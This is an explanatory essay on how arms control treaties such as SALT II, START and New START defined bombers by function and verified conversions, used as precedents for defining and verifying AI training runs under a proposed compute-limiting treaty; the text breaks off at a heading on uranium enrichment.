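# Functional definitions in arms control treaties as precedents for defining AI training

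## What a functional definition is, and what it would have to capture in AI training

Arms control treaties limit the weapons that states may build, keep or test, and each treaty must define which objects and activities its limits cover. These definitions are hardest to write when the same equipment has both permitted and forbidden uses. A treaty on artificial intelligence would face this problem because training and inference use the same specialised chips. Training is the computation that produces or improves an AI model, and inference is running a finished model to get answers. A treaty that bans large training runs but permits inference has to distinguish between the two.

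A functional definition identifies a regulated thing by what it does or can do, regardless of its name or model. Negotiators have written such definitions for bombers, uranium enrichment and chemicals.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains a draft AI treaty of this kind, for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would prohibit new training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP, the additions and multiplications that chips perform) and require runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP to be approved and monitored. People could keep using existing models, including those trained above the limit, such as DeepSeek-R1, which took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Monitoring chips therefore starts with determining whether they are running existing models or training new ones.

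*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) compares the problem with uranium enrichment. The same types of centrifuge can make reactor fuel or, if run longer and in a different configuration, bomb material. States still agreed on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check compliance with it. The comparison is good evidence that states can negotiate and apply a rule about dual-use equipment, but much weaker evidence that the same rule would work on chips. An inspector can sample enriched uranium, whereas a training run produces a file of numbers that, as Shavit points out, its owner can copy undetectably.

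### What happens inside a training run

A current AI model is a neural network, a large set of simple processing units in connected layers. Each connection has a numerical strength, called a weight. Leading models have hundreds of billions of weights or more, and these determine what the model does with any input.

Training adjusts the weights in small steps. Hugging Face's *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, a guide to training on large clusters of chips, divides a typical step into three parts:

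1. In the forward pass, the input goes through the network and an output comes out. For a language model the output is a prediction of the next token, meaning a word or part of a word.
2. In the backward pass, the software works back from the error in that prediction and computes a gradient for each weight, which tells how the error would change if that weight changed slightly.
3. In the weight update, a program called an optimizer uses the gradients to move the weights in the direction that reduces the error.

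For example, a network might have a single weight and output that weight times the input. With a weight of 2 and an input of 3, the output is 6. If the right answer is 9, the squared error is 9. The gradient is 2 × (6 − 9) × 3 = −18, so the error falls as the weight rises. The optimizer subtracts a small fraction of the gradient, say one hundredth, from the weight, which brings it to 2.18. The same input then gives an output of 6.54, and the squared error drops to about 6.

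In practice, training averages the gradients over a large batch of text before each update. Hugging Face puts a typical recent batch at 4 to 60 million tokens. Meta trained Llama 1, an older model, on 1.4 trillion tokens in batches of about 4 million, which comes to about 350,000 updates. Between updates, the chips may run many forward and backward passes without changing any weights, which matters to anyone who wants to define training as "changing the weights" and then detect it.

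Inference needs only the forward pass. The model predicts a token, adds it to the text and predicts the next, while its weights stay fixed. According to lecture slides from the University of Rochester, the forward pass in training is essentially the same computation as inference, and the backward pass occurs only in training. A definition could therefore use the backward pass to distinguish a single step of training from a single step of inference.

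### Where the line gets blurred

Developers train AI models in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict enormous quantities of text or other data. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Post-training then refines the model. It includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples, such as radiological images or well-written answers to questions.

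Training also includes reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a scoring method rates them, and an algorithm updates the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The scores may come from a second model that predicts human preferences, or from an automatic check of whether a mathematical answer is correct. Türkoğlu (2026) reports in *Large Language Models* that reinforcement learning raised DeepSeek-R1-Zero's score from 15.6% to 77.9% on the problems of a 2024 mathematics competition.

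Reinforcement learning is awkward for treaty drafters because the step in which the model writes answers is itself inference. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that fine-tuning on prepared examples keeps training and inference clearly apart, whereas reinforcement fine-tuning blurs the line by using the model's own inference outputs as training material. A company could generate millions of answers on one set of chips, which would run only inference, and update the weights on another.

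Conversely, a model can perform better without any change to its weights. According to Türkoğlu, worked examples in the prompt raised the accuracy of GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model, on a set of trivia questions from 64.3% to 71.2%. Prompts that demonstrated step-by-step reasoning raised a Google model's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 17.9% to 56.9%. A definition based only on improved performance would cover this kind of prompting, which almost nobody would call training. Basing the definition on weight changes would exclude such prompting, but also a growing source of capability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes recent progress increasingly to post-training and to extra computation at the time of use.

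From here on, the working definition of training is computation that changes a model's weights to improve its performance. Legal texts define training differently. Even under this definition, it can be unclear when training ends, because developers often continue to fine-tune a model after its release.

### How much computation each use takes

Engineers estimate the computation from the number of parameters, N (for practical purposes, the weights), and the number of tokens the model processes, T.

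In the forward pass, each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition per token, so the pass takes about 2NT operations. The backward pass takes twice as many, about 4NT. How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* derives this from the matrix multiplications that make up most of the computation. For each matrix multiplication in the forward pass, the backward pass needs two of the same size. One computes the gradient for the weights, and the other computes the gradient for the layer's inputs, which earlier layers need to compute their own gradients.

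Training ≈ 2NT + 4NT = 6NT

Inference ≈ 2NT

Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × 10¹² = 4.8 × 10²² FLOP, which would put the run in the monitored band of the draft by Scher and colleagues. Answering a request with 1,000 tokens takes only 1.6 × 10¹³ FLOP. But a popular model answers many requests, and once it has processed 3 trillion tokens for its users, inference has used as much computation as training did. An inspector therefore can't tell training from inference by the total number of operations read off a data centre's chips alone.

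Computation is harder to count for reinforcement learning. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) applies the same 6NT to each training step. Generating the answers takes additional forward passes, at about 2N operations per token. If the developer trains once on every answer, inference makes up a quarter of the total computation. If the developer generates four answers of equal length for each one used in an update, the share is more than half. A treaty with a FLOP threshold would have to specify whether inference operations count toward it.

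The formula leaves other ambiguities that a lawyer would need to resolve, because two people could honestly report different totals for the same training run. It ignores part of the computation used to relate distant words to one another, which becomes dominant only for very long texts (beyond roughly 64,000 tokens for a large model). Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token, so *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, counts only the active ones. Developers also save memory by discarding intermediate results and computing them again later, so Hugging Face distinguishes the operations the hardware performs from the smaller number the model strictly requires.

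Post-training can take much less compute than pre-training. GPT-3's pre-training took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, or about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP. To turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a version that follows instructions, OpenAI used 4.9 petaflop/s-days for supervised fine-tuning and 60 for reinforcement learning, again according to Türkoğlu. The reinforcement learning run comes to about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP, half of the lower threshold in the draft treaty. Yet raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. These models are old, and a model that raters prefer is not necessarily more dangerous. Still, a drafter must choose whether to count each run's compute separately or add it to all the compute previously used to train the model.

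### Five ways to define a regulated thing

Treaty drafters have several options besides function, and most real clauses combine them.

- By name: the text lists the item. Sarin and mustard gas are examples from the Chemical Weapons Convention that the Council on Foreign Relations gives in its account of arms control.
- By design: the text describes how the item is built. Restrictions of this sort go back a long way in arms control, as the encyclopedia article *Arms Control and Disarmament* explains, and an AI version might cover chips with very fast links to other chips, as Shavit does when he sets data-centre chips apart from gaming ones.
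- By function: the text describes what the item does or can do. START, the 1991 treaty on US and Soviet strategic arms, defines an "air base" in the annex reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists as a facility where heavy bombers have their base and support, with exceptions for production, flight-test and training sites.
- By purpose: the text turns on what the owner intends. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's general purpose criterion, a toxic chemical is a weapon unless its purpose, type and quantity fit permitted uses.
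- By measured threshold: the text sets a number, such as 10²⁴ FLOP.

A ban on "training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP" combines a functional term, "training", with a compute threshold. The threshold alone would not distinguish training from inference, because inference at a large enough scale also exceeds 10²⁴ FLOP.

A functional definition can be based on what a thing does or on what it can do, and the choice matters unusually much for AI. Where equipment can perform only the permitted task, a treaty can define the forbidden class by capability, and inspectors can check the equipment. But chips that train large models can also run them, so a capability test would restrict the permitted activity along with the banned one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) lists inference-only chips among the technologies whose development should start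 early. If such chips came to do most of the world's inference, a definition by design or capability would become far more attractive. Until then, the definition has to be based on an activity, which is harder to inspect than equipment.

### Remote monitoring and inspectors on the ground

States check compliance in two main ways. One is national technical means of verification, which are a state's own remote systems, mainly satellites, for monitoring other states. The term entered treaty language with the US–Soviet Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) and was deliberately vague because publicly acknowledging satellite photography was a sensitive matter with Moscow. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Verification and implementation* describes sensors in space, in the air, at sea and on land, including seismic instruments that detect underground nuclear tests.

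The Consortium distinguishes three kinds of on-site inspection. Baseline inspections establish what is at a site at the outset, routine inspections follow a schedule, and challenge inspections are triggered by suspected cheating. Treaties often combine inspections with remote monitoring. UNIDIR's *Coming to Terms with Security* (2023) lists both for the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, along with data exchanges and permanent monitoring at the gates of a missile factory.

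The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* notes that monitoring can give early warning of attempts to evade a treaty. This works only if the definition concerns something that monitors can detect, and a satellite can photograph a data centre but not a backward pass. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats satellite images as a less robust supplement to other methods, and the draft by Scher and colleagues would give inspectors continuing physical access to the chips from the beginning. Scher and Thiergart likewise expect that inspections could often replace technical methods that do not exist yet. An AI treaty would probably rely on inspectors more heavily than SALT did, which is a political as well as a practical drawback.

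### Four questions for comparing definitions

Because these treaties cover such different things, it helps to ask the same four questions about each: what act or capability does the treaty define, what can an outsider observe of it, who bears the burden of proof, and how do the parties change the definition?

For AI, the defined act could be anything from a single weight update to a completed training run above some total amount of compute, and the capability of the hardware is a poor substitute for either. The choice of act limits what inspectors can observe. Shavit notes that training a model for social benefit and training one for criminal misuse need the same hardware, differ at most in code and data, and are hard to tell apart by observation. A definition based on purpose would therefore be harder for inspectors to verify than one based on function. Baker and colleagues add that inspectors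 must confirm that the declared uses of chips are what the owner claims and make sure that there are no undeclared uses.

When evidence is thin, the burden of proof often decides the case. A treaty can put that burden on the owner through a rebuttable presumption, which treats an item as covered until its owner shows that it is not. Baker and colleagues mention a related rule from nuclear non-proliferation, under which inspectors may take a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation. Shavit's scheme also puts work on the owner, who must keep records of each training run and show that they match traces saved by the chips. Putting the burden on owners makes inspection easier, but it is harder on an honest operator with bad records, and a state that distrusts the inspectors may see it as permission to pry.

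A fixed limit on training operations becomes less strict as algorithms and data improve. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP some years from now will be more capable, perhaps much more, than one trained with the same amount today. Scher and colleagues would let the parties amend their thresholds after the agreement takes effect. They give this power to a small body, with the United States and China as its first members. A small council can act quickly, but most of the states bound by a new threshold would have had no vote on it.

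## Bombers under SALT II, START and New START

A long-range bomber can drop ordinary or nuclear bombs, and a manufacturer can build a tanker or a submarine hunter on the same airframe. Washington and Moscow still limited nuclear bombers in three treaties: SALT II (signed in 1979), START (1991) and New START (2010). Each treaty required each side to distinguish the other's counted aircraft from similar-looking aircraft that didn't count. SALT II relied on satellites for this. START and New START added inspectors, and the New START parties disagreed about how much an inspector could confirm.

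The phrase "functionally related observable differences" comes from SALT II, though writers on arms control often credit it to START. START's negotiators replaced it with "distinguishable".

### What SALT II counted as a heavy bomber

SALT II limited each side to a combined total of 2,400 launchers of intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), launchers of submarine-launched ballistic missiles (SLBMs), heavy bombers and long-range ballistic missiles carried by aircraft. The limit was to fall to 2,250 in 1981. Within that total, a ceiling of 1,320 applied to missiles with multiple independently targetable warheads (MIRVs) and to heavy bombers equipped for long-range cruise missiles. How an aircraft counted therefore depended on whether it was a heavy bomber and, if so, whether it was equipped for long-range cruise missiles.

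The Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1979) reproduces the definition, Article II(3), together with the agreed interpretations that Carter and Brezhnev also signed. Four groups of aircraft are heavy bombers:

- current types, by name: the B-52 and B-1 for the United States, the Tupolev-95 and Myasishchev types for the Soviet Union;
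- future types that "can carry out the mission of a heavy bomber" much as the current ones do, or better;
- types equipped for cruise missiles with a range over 600 kilometres;
- types equipped for air-to-surface ballistic missiles, again with a range over 600 kilometres.

The named types needed no test. Only the clause on future types is functional, and it is vague. The negotiators did not settle whether similarity between bombers depended on range, load or the air defences a bomber could get through. They left the criteria to the Standing Consultative Commission, a joint US–Soviet body dating from 1972, and agreed to decide case by case.

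A further interpretation limits "bombers" to types of airplane initially built to carry bombs or missiles. An airliner with the range of a B-52 therefore falls outside the definition, though a government could in principle arm it with missiles. Article VIII, in the American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, closes that gap by banning both sides from converting aircraft other than bombers into planes that can do a heavy bomber's job, and from flight-testing long-range cruise missiles from such aircraft.

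Article VI specifies when an aircraft starts to count toward the limits. A bomber converted to carry long-range cruise missiles counts once it leaves the building where the conversion took place, which a satellite might detect. It keeps counting, even in storage or under repair, until its owner dismantles it, destroys it or removes it from the total by an agreed procedure.

### The escape clause

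Defining heavy bombers by type also covers aircraft that have no bombing role, which a state won't want to count toward its ceiling. Under the Fourth Agreed Statement to Article II(3) of SALT II, every bomber of a covered type is therefore a heavy bomber unless that individual aircraft has functionally related observable differences showing that it can't do a heavy bomber's job.

The treaty defines these as differences "in the observable features of airplanes which indicate whether or not" they can perform the mission in question. The other side must be able to verify the differences by its national technical means, in practice mostly satellites, and the owner may take cooperative measures to help.

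The difference must be both functional and observable. A red stripe along the fuselage would be visible but would not affect the aircraft's ability to bomb, while a missing bomb-release circuit would affect that ability but could not be photographed by satellite. Removing the bomb bay and visibly closing the opening with fixed skin meets both requirements. Article XV supports the scheme by forbidding each side to interfere with the other's satellites or to conceal things deliberately, although it does not require either side to change existing construction or conversion practices.

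The Fourth Agreed Statement sets a lower bar for one group of aircraft:

| Aircraft | Class it would leave | Difference it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Any aircraft of a heavy-bomber type | Heavy bombers | A functionally related observable difference showing that it cannot perform a heavy bomber's mission |
| An aircraft of another type equipped for long-range cruise missiles | Bombers equipped for those missiles | A functionally related observable difference showing that it cannot perform that mission |
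| A B-52, B-1, Tupolev-95 or Myasishchev | Heavy bombers equipped for long-range cruise missiles | Any externally observable difference from the bombers equipped for them |

The test was probably easier because little was at stake. A B-52 that left the cruise-missile class was still a heavy bomber and counted toward the overall ceiling of 2,250. Suppose a state has 100 B-52s and equips 40 of them for cruise missiles. If all 100 look alike, all 100 count toward the ceiling of 1,320. If the 40 have a fairing on the wing that the other 60 lack, only the 40 count toward it. The fairing needn't have anything to do with missiles, because it only has to distinguish the two groups.

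The burden of proof is on the owner in every row of the table, because an aircraft of a covered type counts until its owner builds in a difference that the other side can see.

### The Myasishchev tankers and the Tu-142

The Soviet Union used 31 Myasishchev aircraft as tankers, which refuel other planes in flight. Because Article II(3) names the Myasishchev as a heavy bomber, the tankers would have counted toward the ceiling. The parties agreed that, within six months of the treaty's entry into force, the Soviet Union would give all 31 functionally related observable differences showing that they could not perform a heavy bomber's mission.

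The clause does not specify the alteration. Moscow could choose any change that American analysts could see from above and that would let them conclude the aircraft couldn't bomb. New markings would not have supported that conclusion. These aircraft were used only as tankers, but the test is what an aircraft can do, and a tanker with a working bomb bay is still a possible bomber. The United States never ratified SALT II, so the six-month period never formally started.

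The negotiators treated another Soviet aircraft, the Tupolev-142, differently. Soviet designers developed this anti-submarine plane from the Tupolev-95, so classifying it by type was awkward. The Fifth Agreed Statement simply declares that Tupolev-142s "in their current configuration", meaning for anti-submarine warfare, are a different type from the named heavy bombers. It also exempts them from the Fourth Agreed Statement, so the Soviet Union did not have to add any feature to them.

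The exemption covered the Tupolev-142 only in its anti-submarine configuration, so an aircraft refitted for bombing would fall outside it. The Soviet Union could keep improving the aircraft as an anti-submarine system. The parties also agreed that the exemption set no precedent for designating future heavy bombers, or for later applying the usual test to the Tupolev-142 itself.

Excluding existing equipment this way is cheap and quick because nothing has to be modified. But the statement doesn't specify any feature by which an observer could tell that the "current configuration" has ended. Unlike the 31 tankers, which were to carry evidence of their status on the airframe, the Tupolev-142 was excluded on the basis of an American judgement about what its equipment amounted to in 1979.

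### One test counts for the whole type

SALT II's rules for missiles use the same logic as its rules for bombers. Once a side has developed and tested a launcher for ICBMs, every launcher of that type counts as an ICBM launcher. Once it has flight-tested a missile type with two or more independently targetable warheads, every missile of that type counts as having them, even if the side has also tested the type with a single warhead. If one cruise missile of a type can fly more than 600 kilometres, every missile of that type counts as long-range.

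These are type rules, and they exist because satellites can't show how many warheads are inside a silo. Outsiders can follow a flight test, however, because it is a large event. The rule therefore depends on whether the owner has ever tested the type in a particular way, which the other side can often determine, rather than on what a given silo contains.

These rules overcount some weapons, to the owner's disadvantage. SALT II counts all the ICBM launchers in two Soviet areas, Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, as launchers of missiles with multiple warheads. For any silo that either side converted later, the treaty requires an externally observable design feature that distinguishes launchers of multiple-warhead missiles from other launchers. A side could avoid overcounting by making its equipment look different, or by never running the test that would trigger the rule.

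The classification then depends on how the treaty distinguishes one type from another. START's annex of definitions, reproduced in the State Department's *Terms and Their Definitions*, sets numerical thresholds for missiles. For example, a missile is a new type if its launch weight or length differs by ten per cent or more from that of every earlier type, or if the diameter of its first stage differs by five per cent or more. Such thresholds encourage designs that fall just below them, but they leave less to argue about. The annex has no comparable list for aircraft. Its test for whether one plane is a modification of another is whether the designs are "essentially identical".

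### The Backfire dispute

SALT II's negotiators spent years arguing over the Soviet Tu-22M, a bomber that neither a list of names nor a functional test could easily classify. The Tu-22M, which NATO called the Backfire, was a fast twin-engined aircraft suited to targets in Europe and at sea. *The Backfire Bomber and the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks*, a case study Croker wrote as a US Air Force colonel in 1979–80, follows the argument from inside the American government.

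Early American analysis gave the Backfire a maximum range of 4,775 to 5,200 nautical miles (about 8,800 to 9,600 kilometres) at high altitude and subsonic speed, which would have been enough to reach the United States. The first version fell short of that range, and a redesigned one did better. Whether the plane could do a heavy bomber's job depended on the assumed mission. According to a *New York Times* report that Croker quotes, it probably could not fly to the United States and back without refuelling, and the Soviet Union had no tanker fleet for the purpose. It could get there on a one-way suicide mission, however, and it had a probe for refuelling in the air.

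The Americans had their own reason not to press the point about refuelling: their strategic bombers depended heavily on tankers, and Washington wanted to keep the tanker fleet out of the talks. The delegation's intelligence estimates therefore assumed no refuelling. The Central Intelligence Agency and the Defense Intelligence Agency then disagreed about the estimates, and the chief American negotiator, U. Alexis Johnson, concluded that his side had a weak case. In 1975 a working group on definitions grew so acrimonious that Johnson ordered his delegation to stop trying to define "heavy bomber".

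He also objected on practical grounds that counting the Backfire under the ceiling of 2,400 would have forced the Soviet Union to give up other weapons, and he saw no chance of its agreeing. The parties settled this only in the last days before the 1979 Vienna summit, when the Soviet Union gave a separate statement about the aircraft and the United States accepted that it was not a heavy bomber. Croker thought the concession would be very hard to reverse.

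More careful wording might not have helped. The test of whether an aircraft "can carry out the mission" works when the answer is clear. The Backfire could do it under some assumptions about refuelling, altitude and whether the crew would return, but not under others, and each government preferred the assumptions that suited it.

### START measures the bomber

START's negotiators wrote the assumptions about range into the definition. A bomber is a heavy bomber if any aircraft of its type has a range greater than 8,000 kilometres or is equipped for long-range nuclear air-launched cruise missiles. The treaty's annex defines range as the distance an aircraft can fly without refuelling, with full tanks and a load of 7,500 kilograms, on the flight profile that burns the least fuel per kilometre. It also limits the fuel left after landing to five per cent of capacity, according to the copy at the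 Federation of American Scientists.

This settles what the parties are to measure, but only the aircraft's owner can fly it to take the measurements. START therefore uses a rebuttable presumption. If any bomber of a type has a planform area (roughly, its area seen from above) of more than 310 square metres, the type counts as a heavy bomber even if the owner hasn't declared it one. To rebut this, the owner must give a joint commission information that shows, to the other side's satisfaction, that the bomber meets neither criterion.

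The rule uses area as a proxy for range because large aircraft tend to fly far, and a satellite can measure an aircraft's area but not how far it flies with 7,500 kilograms on board. Once the area triggers the presumption, the side that has the data bears the burden of proof about range. But requiring proof "to the satisfaction of the other Party" gives a hostile government something close to a veto.

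START also turned SALT II's exemption for one named aircraft, the Tupolev-142, into a general rule. A bomber doesn't count if its owner has tested, equipped and configured it exclusively for maritime operations, it isn't equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles, and it isn't a model or modification of a counted heavy bomber. The exemption doesn't cover an aircraft whose design is essentially identical to that of a counted bomber.

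### Why "distinguishable" needs two kinds of difference

START required certain items, including the various categories of heavy bomber, to be "distinguishable" from one another. Its annex defines "distinguishable" as different "on the basis of the totality of functional and external differences" that the other side can observe by national technical means. If the inspecting side considers those observations inconclusive, the differences must be visible during inspection.

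According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Annex on Terms and Their Definitions*, there must always be a functional difference, because functional differences "make one item truly different from another". Otherwise, a state could paint half its bombers grey and declare them harmless. If the functional difference is inside the aircraft and can't be seen from a distance, the owner must also add an external difference.

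One bomber might be equipped for nuclear cruise missiles while another of the same model has been converted for ordinary bombs. The functional difference might be a set of fittings missing from the converted bomber's weapons bay. Its owner could add an external feature, such as a fairing, to show observers which category the owner claims the bomber is in. An inspector could check that claim by looking into the bay.

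Under SALT II, the differences between aircraft had to be verifiable by satellite. START dropped this requirement because inspectors could now examine the aircraft in person. According to the commentary, the owner does not have to make the external feature detectable by satellite or park the aircraft in the open for satellites to see. The feature must, however, always be observable during an inspection.

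For bombers, an agreed statement lets the side that owns the aircraft choose the features, and the commentary adds an implicit duty to make them meaningful. The owner shows the features to the other side at an exhibition. If the visitors aren't satisfied, they can raise the matter in the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission, where the two governments discuss it. Letting the owner choose protects design secrets and means the treaty doesn't have to list the parts of every aircraft. But the commission cannot impose an answer, so a disagreement about what is "meaningful" can remain unresolved.

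### Categories and conversion

START sorted heavy bombers into five categories: those equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles, those equipped for other nuclear weapons, those equipped for non-nuclear weapons, test bombers and training bombers. Only bombers in the first two categories were "deployed heavy bombers", and each bomber in them counted as one toward START's limit of 1,600 delivery vehicles. A state could therefore make room under the limit by moving bombers into the non-nuclear category.

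The annex requires more than a declaration. A heavy bomber equipped for non-nuclear armaments must carry only non-nuclear weapons and meet the conversion requirements in a separate protocol. It must also be "non-modern", meaning that the first aircraft of its type arrived at an air base more than ten years earlier. A state therefore could not build a new bomber and declare it conventional from the start.

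An airplane with a heavy bomber's airframe can also fall outside the heavy-bomber class if it is a "former heavy bomber". This is a reconnaissance, tanker or jamming airplane with no nuclear weapons or other air-to-surface weapons. The owner can build it that way or convert an existing bomber, but either way it must satisfy the protocol. To convert a bomber, the owner may follow the protocol's procedures or use another method whose result meets the same requirements, including one the drafters hadn't thought of. The owner must carry out conversions at a facility it has declared for that purpose.

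The Soviet tankers of 1979 had needed a special clause. Under START they would have had a category.

### How the United States converted its bombers

New START limited each side to 700 deployed missiles and bombers, 1,550 warheads, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, each heavy bomber counted as one warhead, and the limit of 800 was meant to stop either side from keeping a large reserve for a quick build-up.

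Under New START, the United States could put conventional warheads on its ballistic missiles, but these still counted toward the limit on nuclear warheads, as the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* explains. By contrast, a bomber that could deliver only conventional weapons no longer counted. The treaty's protocol, quoted in *New START controversies* (2018), let a party convert a launcher or bomber by "rendering [it] incapable" of employing the missiles or nuclear armaments concerned.

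The US Air Force finished converting its whole fleet of B-1B bombers to non-nuclear use in 2011. It welded metal sleeves into the attachment points for the external pylons that would have held cruise missiles, and removed the cable connectors for nuclear weapons from the weapons bays. No nuclear B-1Bs remained, so inspectors did not have to tell one B-1B from another.

The B-52H was harder because the Air Force wanted to keep part of the fleet nuclear. According to *After New START* (Scappatura and Tanter, 2026), published by the Nautilus Institute, a security research group, the Air Force converted 41 B-52Hs to conventional use between 2015 and early 2017. Thirty of them are still in active service, ten are in long-term storage, and the Air Force lost one in an accident. The active fleet has 46 nuclear-capable B-52Hs and 30 conventional ones.

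*USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads*, an article on the military aviation news site TWZ, quotes a Russian letter that the *Wall Street Journal* obtained. The letter relays the Americans' description of the method. Technicians removed an interconnection box and a switch that passes the enabling code to nuclear weapons. They mounted a plate where the switch had been so that nobody could simply put it back, removed the relevant cable connectors and capped the loose wire bundles.

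These changes were all inside the aircraft. On the outside, nuclear-capable B-52Hs have a prominent antenna on each side of the rear fuselage, and the converted ones do not. Army Recognition's *Nuclear-capable B-52H Stratofortress bomber flies near Venezuela in U.S. show of force* calls these antennas "New START fins". Amateur plane-spotters use them to tell the two kinds of B-52 apart, and Scappatura and Tanter's *Nuclear-capable B-52H Stratofortress bombers* (2024) is a visual guide meant to help host countries do the same. The fins work well as a label, but they can't show how hard it would be to put the switch back.

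### Russia's complaint

Russian inspectors had their first opportunity to examine a converted B-52H no later than December 2015, according to TWZ's *Russia Says Its Own New Weapons Are Exempt After Accusing U.S. Of Violating Nuclear Arms Deal*. On 5 February 2018, the day New START's limits took effect, Russia formally notified the United States that it "cannot confirm" that the converted weapons had become incapable of nuclear use. Scappatura and Tanter think the notification referred to a gap in the inspection rules. Inspectors could look at the weapons bay but had no means of assessing how certain electronic equipment in it worked, so they could not establish that the change was irreversible.

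*New START controversies* recounts that within months Moscow went from saying it couldn't confirm the conversions to accusing Washington of non-compliance. The accusation also covered 56 launch tubes on American submarines, four on each of 14 boats. *Russia Claims US Violating Treaty Over 'Unverified' B-52 Bombers, Missiles* (2019) reports that by January 2019 Russia was suggesting in a letter that the US Congress should hear its side.

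The United States replied that its conversions complied with the treaty, and the text better supports its position. The protocol's phrase, "rendering incapable", describes the aircraft's present state and does not require the change to be permanent. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank critical of New START, accordingly treats Russia's position as a demand to change the treaty (NIPP 2023). It estimates that to meet the demand, the United States would have had to give up several missile submarines and most of its nuclear bomber force, or make a comparable cut in land-based missiles. The 41 bombers and 56 launchers in dispute total 97, nearly an eighth of the ceiling of 800.

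Russia had a point on the facts, though. The Air Force has since estimated that restoring nuclear capability to about 30 B-52s would cost $4.5 million (Albon, 2024, *Air Force says restoring nukes on some B-52s would cost $4.5 million*). That is roughly $150,000 an aircraft, which is very little for a strategic bomber. An official in the B-52 programme office called the work "relatively easy". Mark Gunzinger, a former B-52 pilot, said the wiring was probably still in place and described the partial conversion as a hedge against an uncertain future. But Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, said restoring the capability would cost a great deal.

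Both governments could be right, because a bomber without its enabling switch can't deliver a nuclear weapon today, but a crew with the parts and some months could change that. A definition of "incapable" can settle such a case only if it includes a minimum time or cost for restoring the capability, and the same would be true for a software lock on a chip. New START's drafters could have set a minimum restoration time, or required the owner to destroy a part that is slow to replace. Either rule would have made the limits stricter on both sides, which may be why they chose a weaker one.

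The parties never resolved the dispute. In January 2023 the State Department found Russia out of compliance, according to *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023). Weeks later President Putin suspended Russia's participation, although the treaty has no provision for suspension, as the Arms Control Association's *Understanding the Dispute Over New START* points out. On 28 February Russia stopped sending the required data and notifications, including those on conversions, according to the State Department's *2024 New START Treaty Implementation Report* (2025). The United States halted verification measures in response.

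The Deep Cuts Commission's *New START's Uncertain Future* (2023) judged that, without the treaty, each side could probably still count the other's heavy bombers with fairly high confidence by its own technical means. Confidence about deployed warheads would fall without notifications and inspections. Even an accurate count of bombers would not show whether a converted aircraft had stayed converted.

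### Since the treaty expired

New START ended on 5 February 2026. The parties had used its single five-year extension in 2021 and had no successor ready. In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to the numerical limits for another year if the United States did the same. President Trump said the proposal sounded like a good idea, but the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* notes that he apparently never replied before the deadline. In January 2026 he told the *New York Times*, "If it expires, it expires." The offer covered only the numerical limits and would not have restored inspections or the exchange of data.

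No legal limit on American or Russian strategic weapons is now in force. il Giornale's *Gli Usa rialzano lo scudo atomico* describes a Russian decision to stay within the old limit on deployed warheads. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. Those six months ran out in August, when Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that no dialogue was under way. The United States still wanted a better agreement that included China.

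Movement in the autumn has so far been limited to statements. VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm trong kiểm soát* reports that Trump said on 19 October that he was willing to discuss nuclear disarmament with Putin and Xi Jinping at a summit in China in November. The next day the Kremlin's spokesman called for urgent talks and insisted that they take account of the British and French arsenals. On 16 November the American ambassador to NATO said a new treaty among all the nuclear powers was possible, according to *В США допустили появление нового договора об ограничении вооружений* (2026), from the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti.

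Section 1626 of the US defence authorisation act for 2025, which President Biden signed in December 2024, permits but does not require the Secretary of the Air Force to restore nuclear capability to the converted B-52s once New START is no longer in force. According to Scappatura and Tanter, any such work must begin within 30 days of the treaty's expiry and finish by the end of 2029. Shortly after the expiry, the Air Force's Global Strike Command told TWZ that it could convert the entire B-52 fleet "if directed by the President". TWZ added that the government had not yet set out a specific plan to change its nuclear posture.

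Restoring all 30 active aircraft would raise the number of nuclear-capable B-52s from 46 to 76, and restoring the ten in storage as well would raise it to 86. Each B-52 can carry up to 20 nuclear cruise missiles, although New START counted each nuclear-capable bomber as one warhead. The 76 could carry 1,520 missiles, compared with 920 for the present 46. But the Air Force has only about 500 such missiles assigned to its B-52s, so for now the supply of missiles would limit a build-up more than the number of converted bombers would.

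## Enrichment levels in nuclear safeguards and the Iran deal

SALT II and START sorted bombers into classes. Uranium is harder to sort because reactor fuel and bomb material differ only in their share of one isotope, uranium-235. Governments have drawn legal lines at particular percentages. The best known, at 20%, separates low-enriched from high-enriched uranium, but a plant that has reached 20% has already done about nine-tenths of the work of making bomb material.

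### What an enrichment plant does

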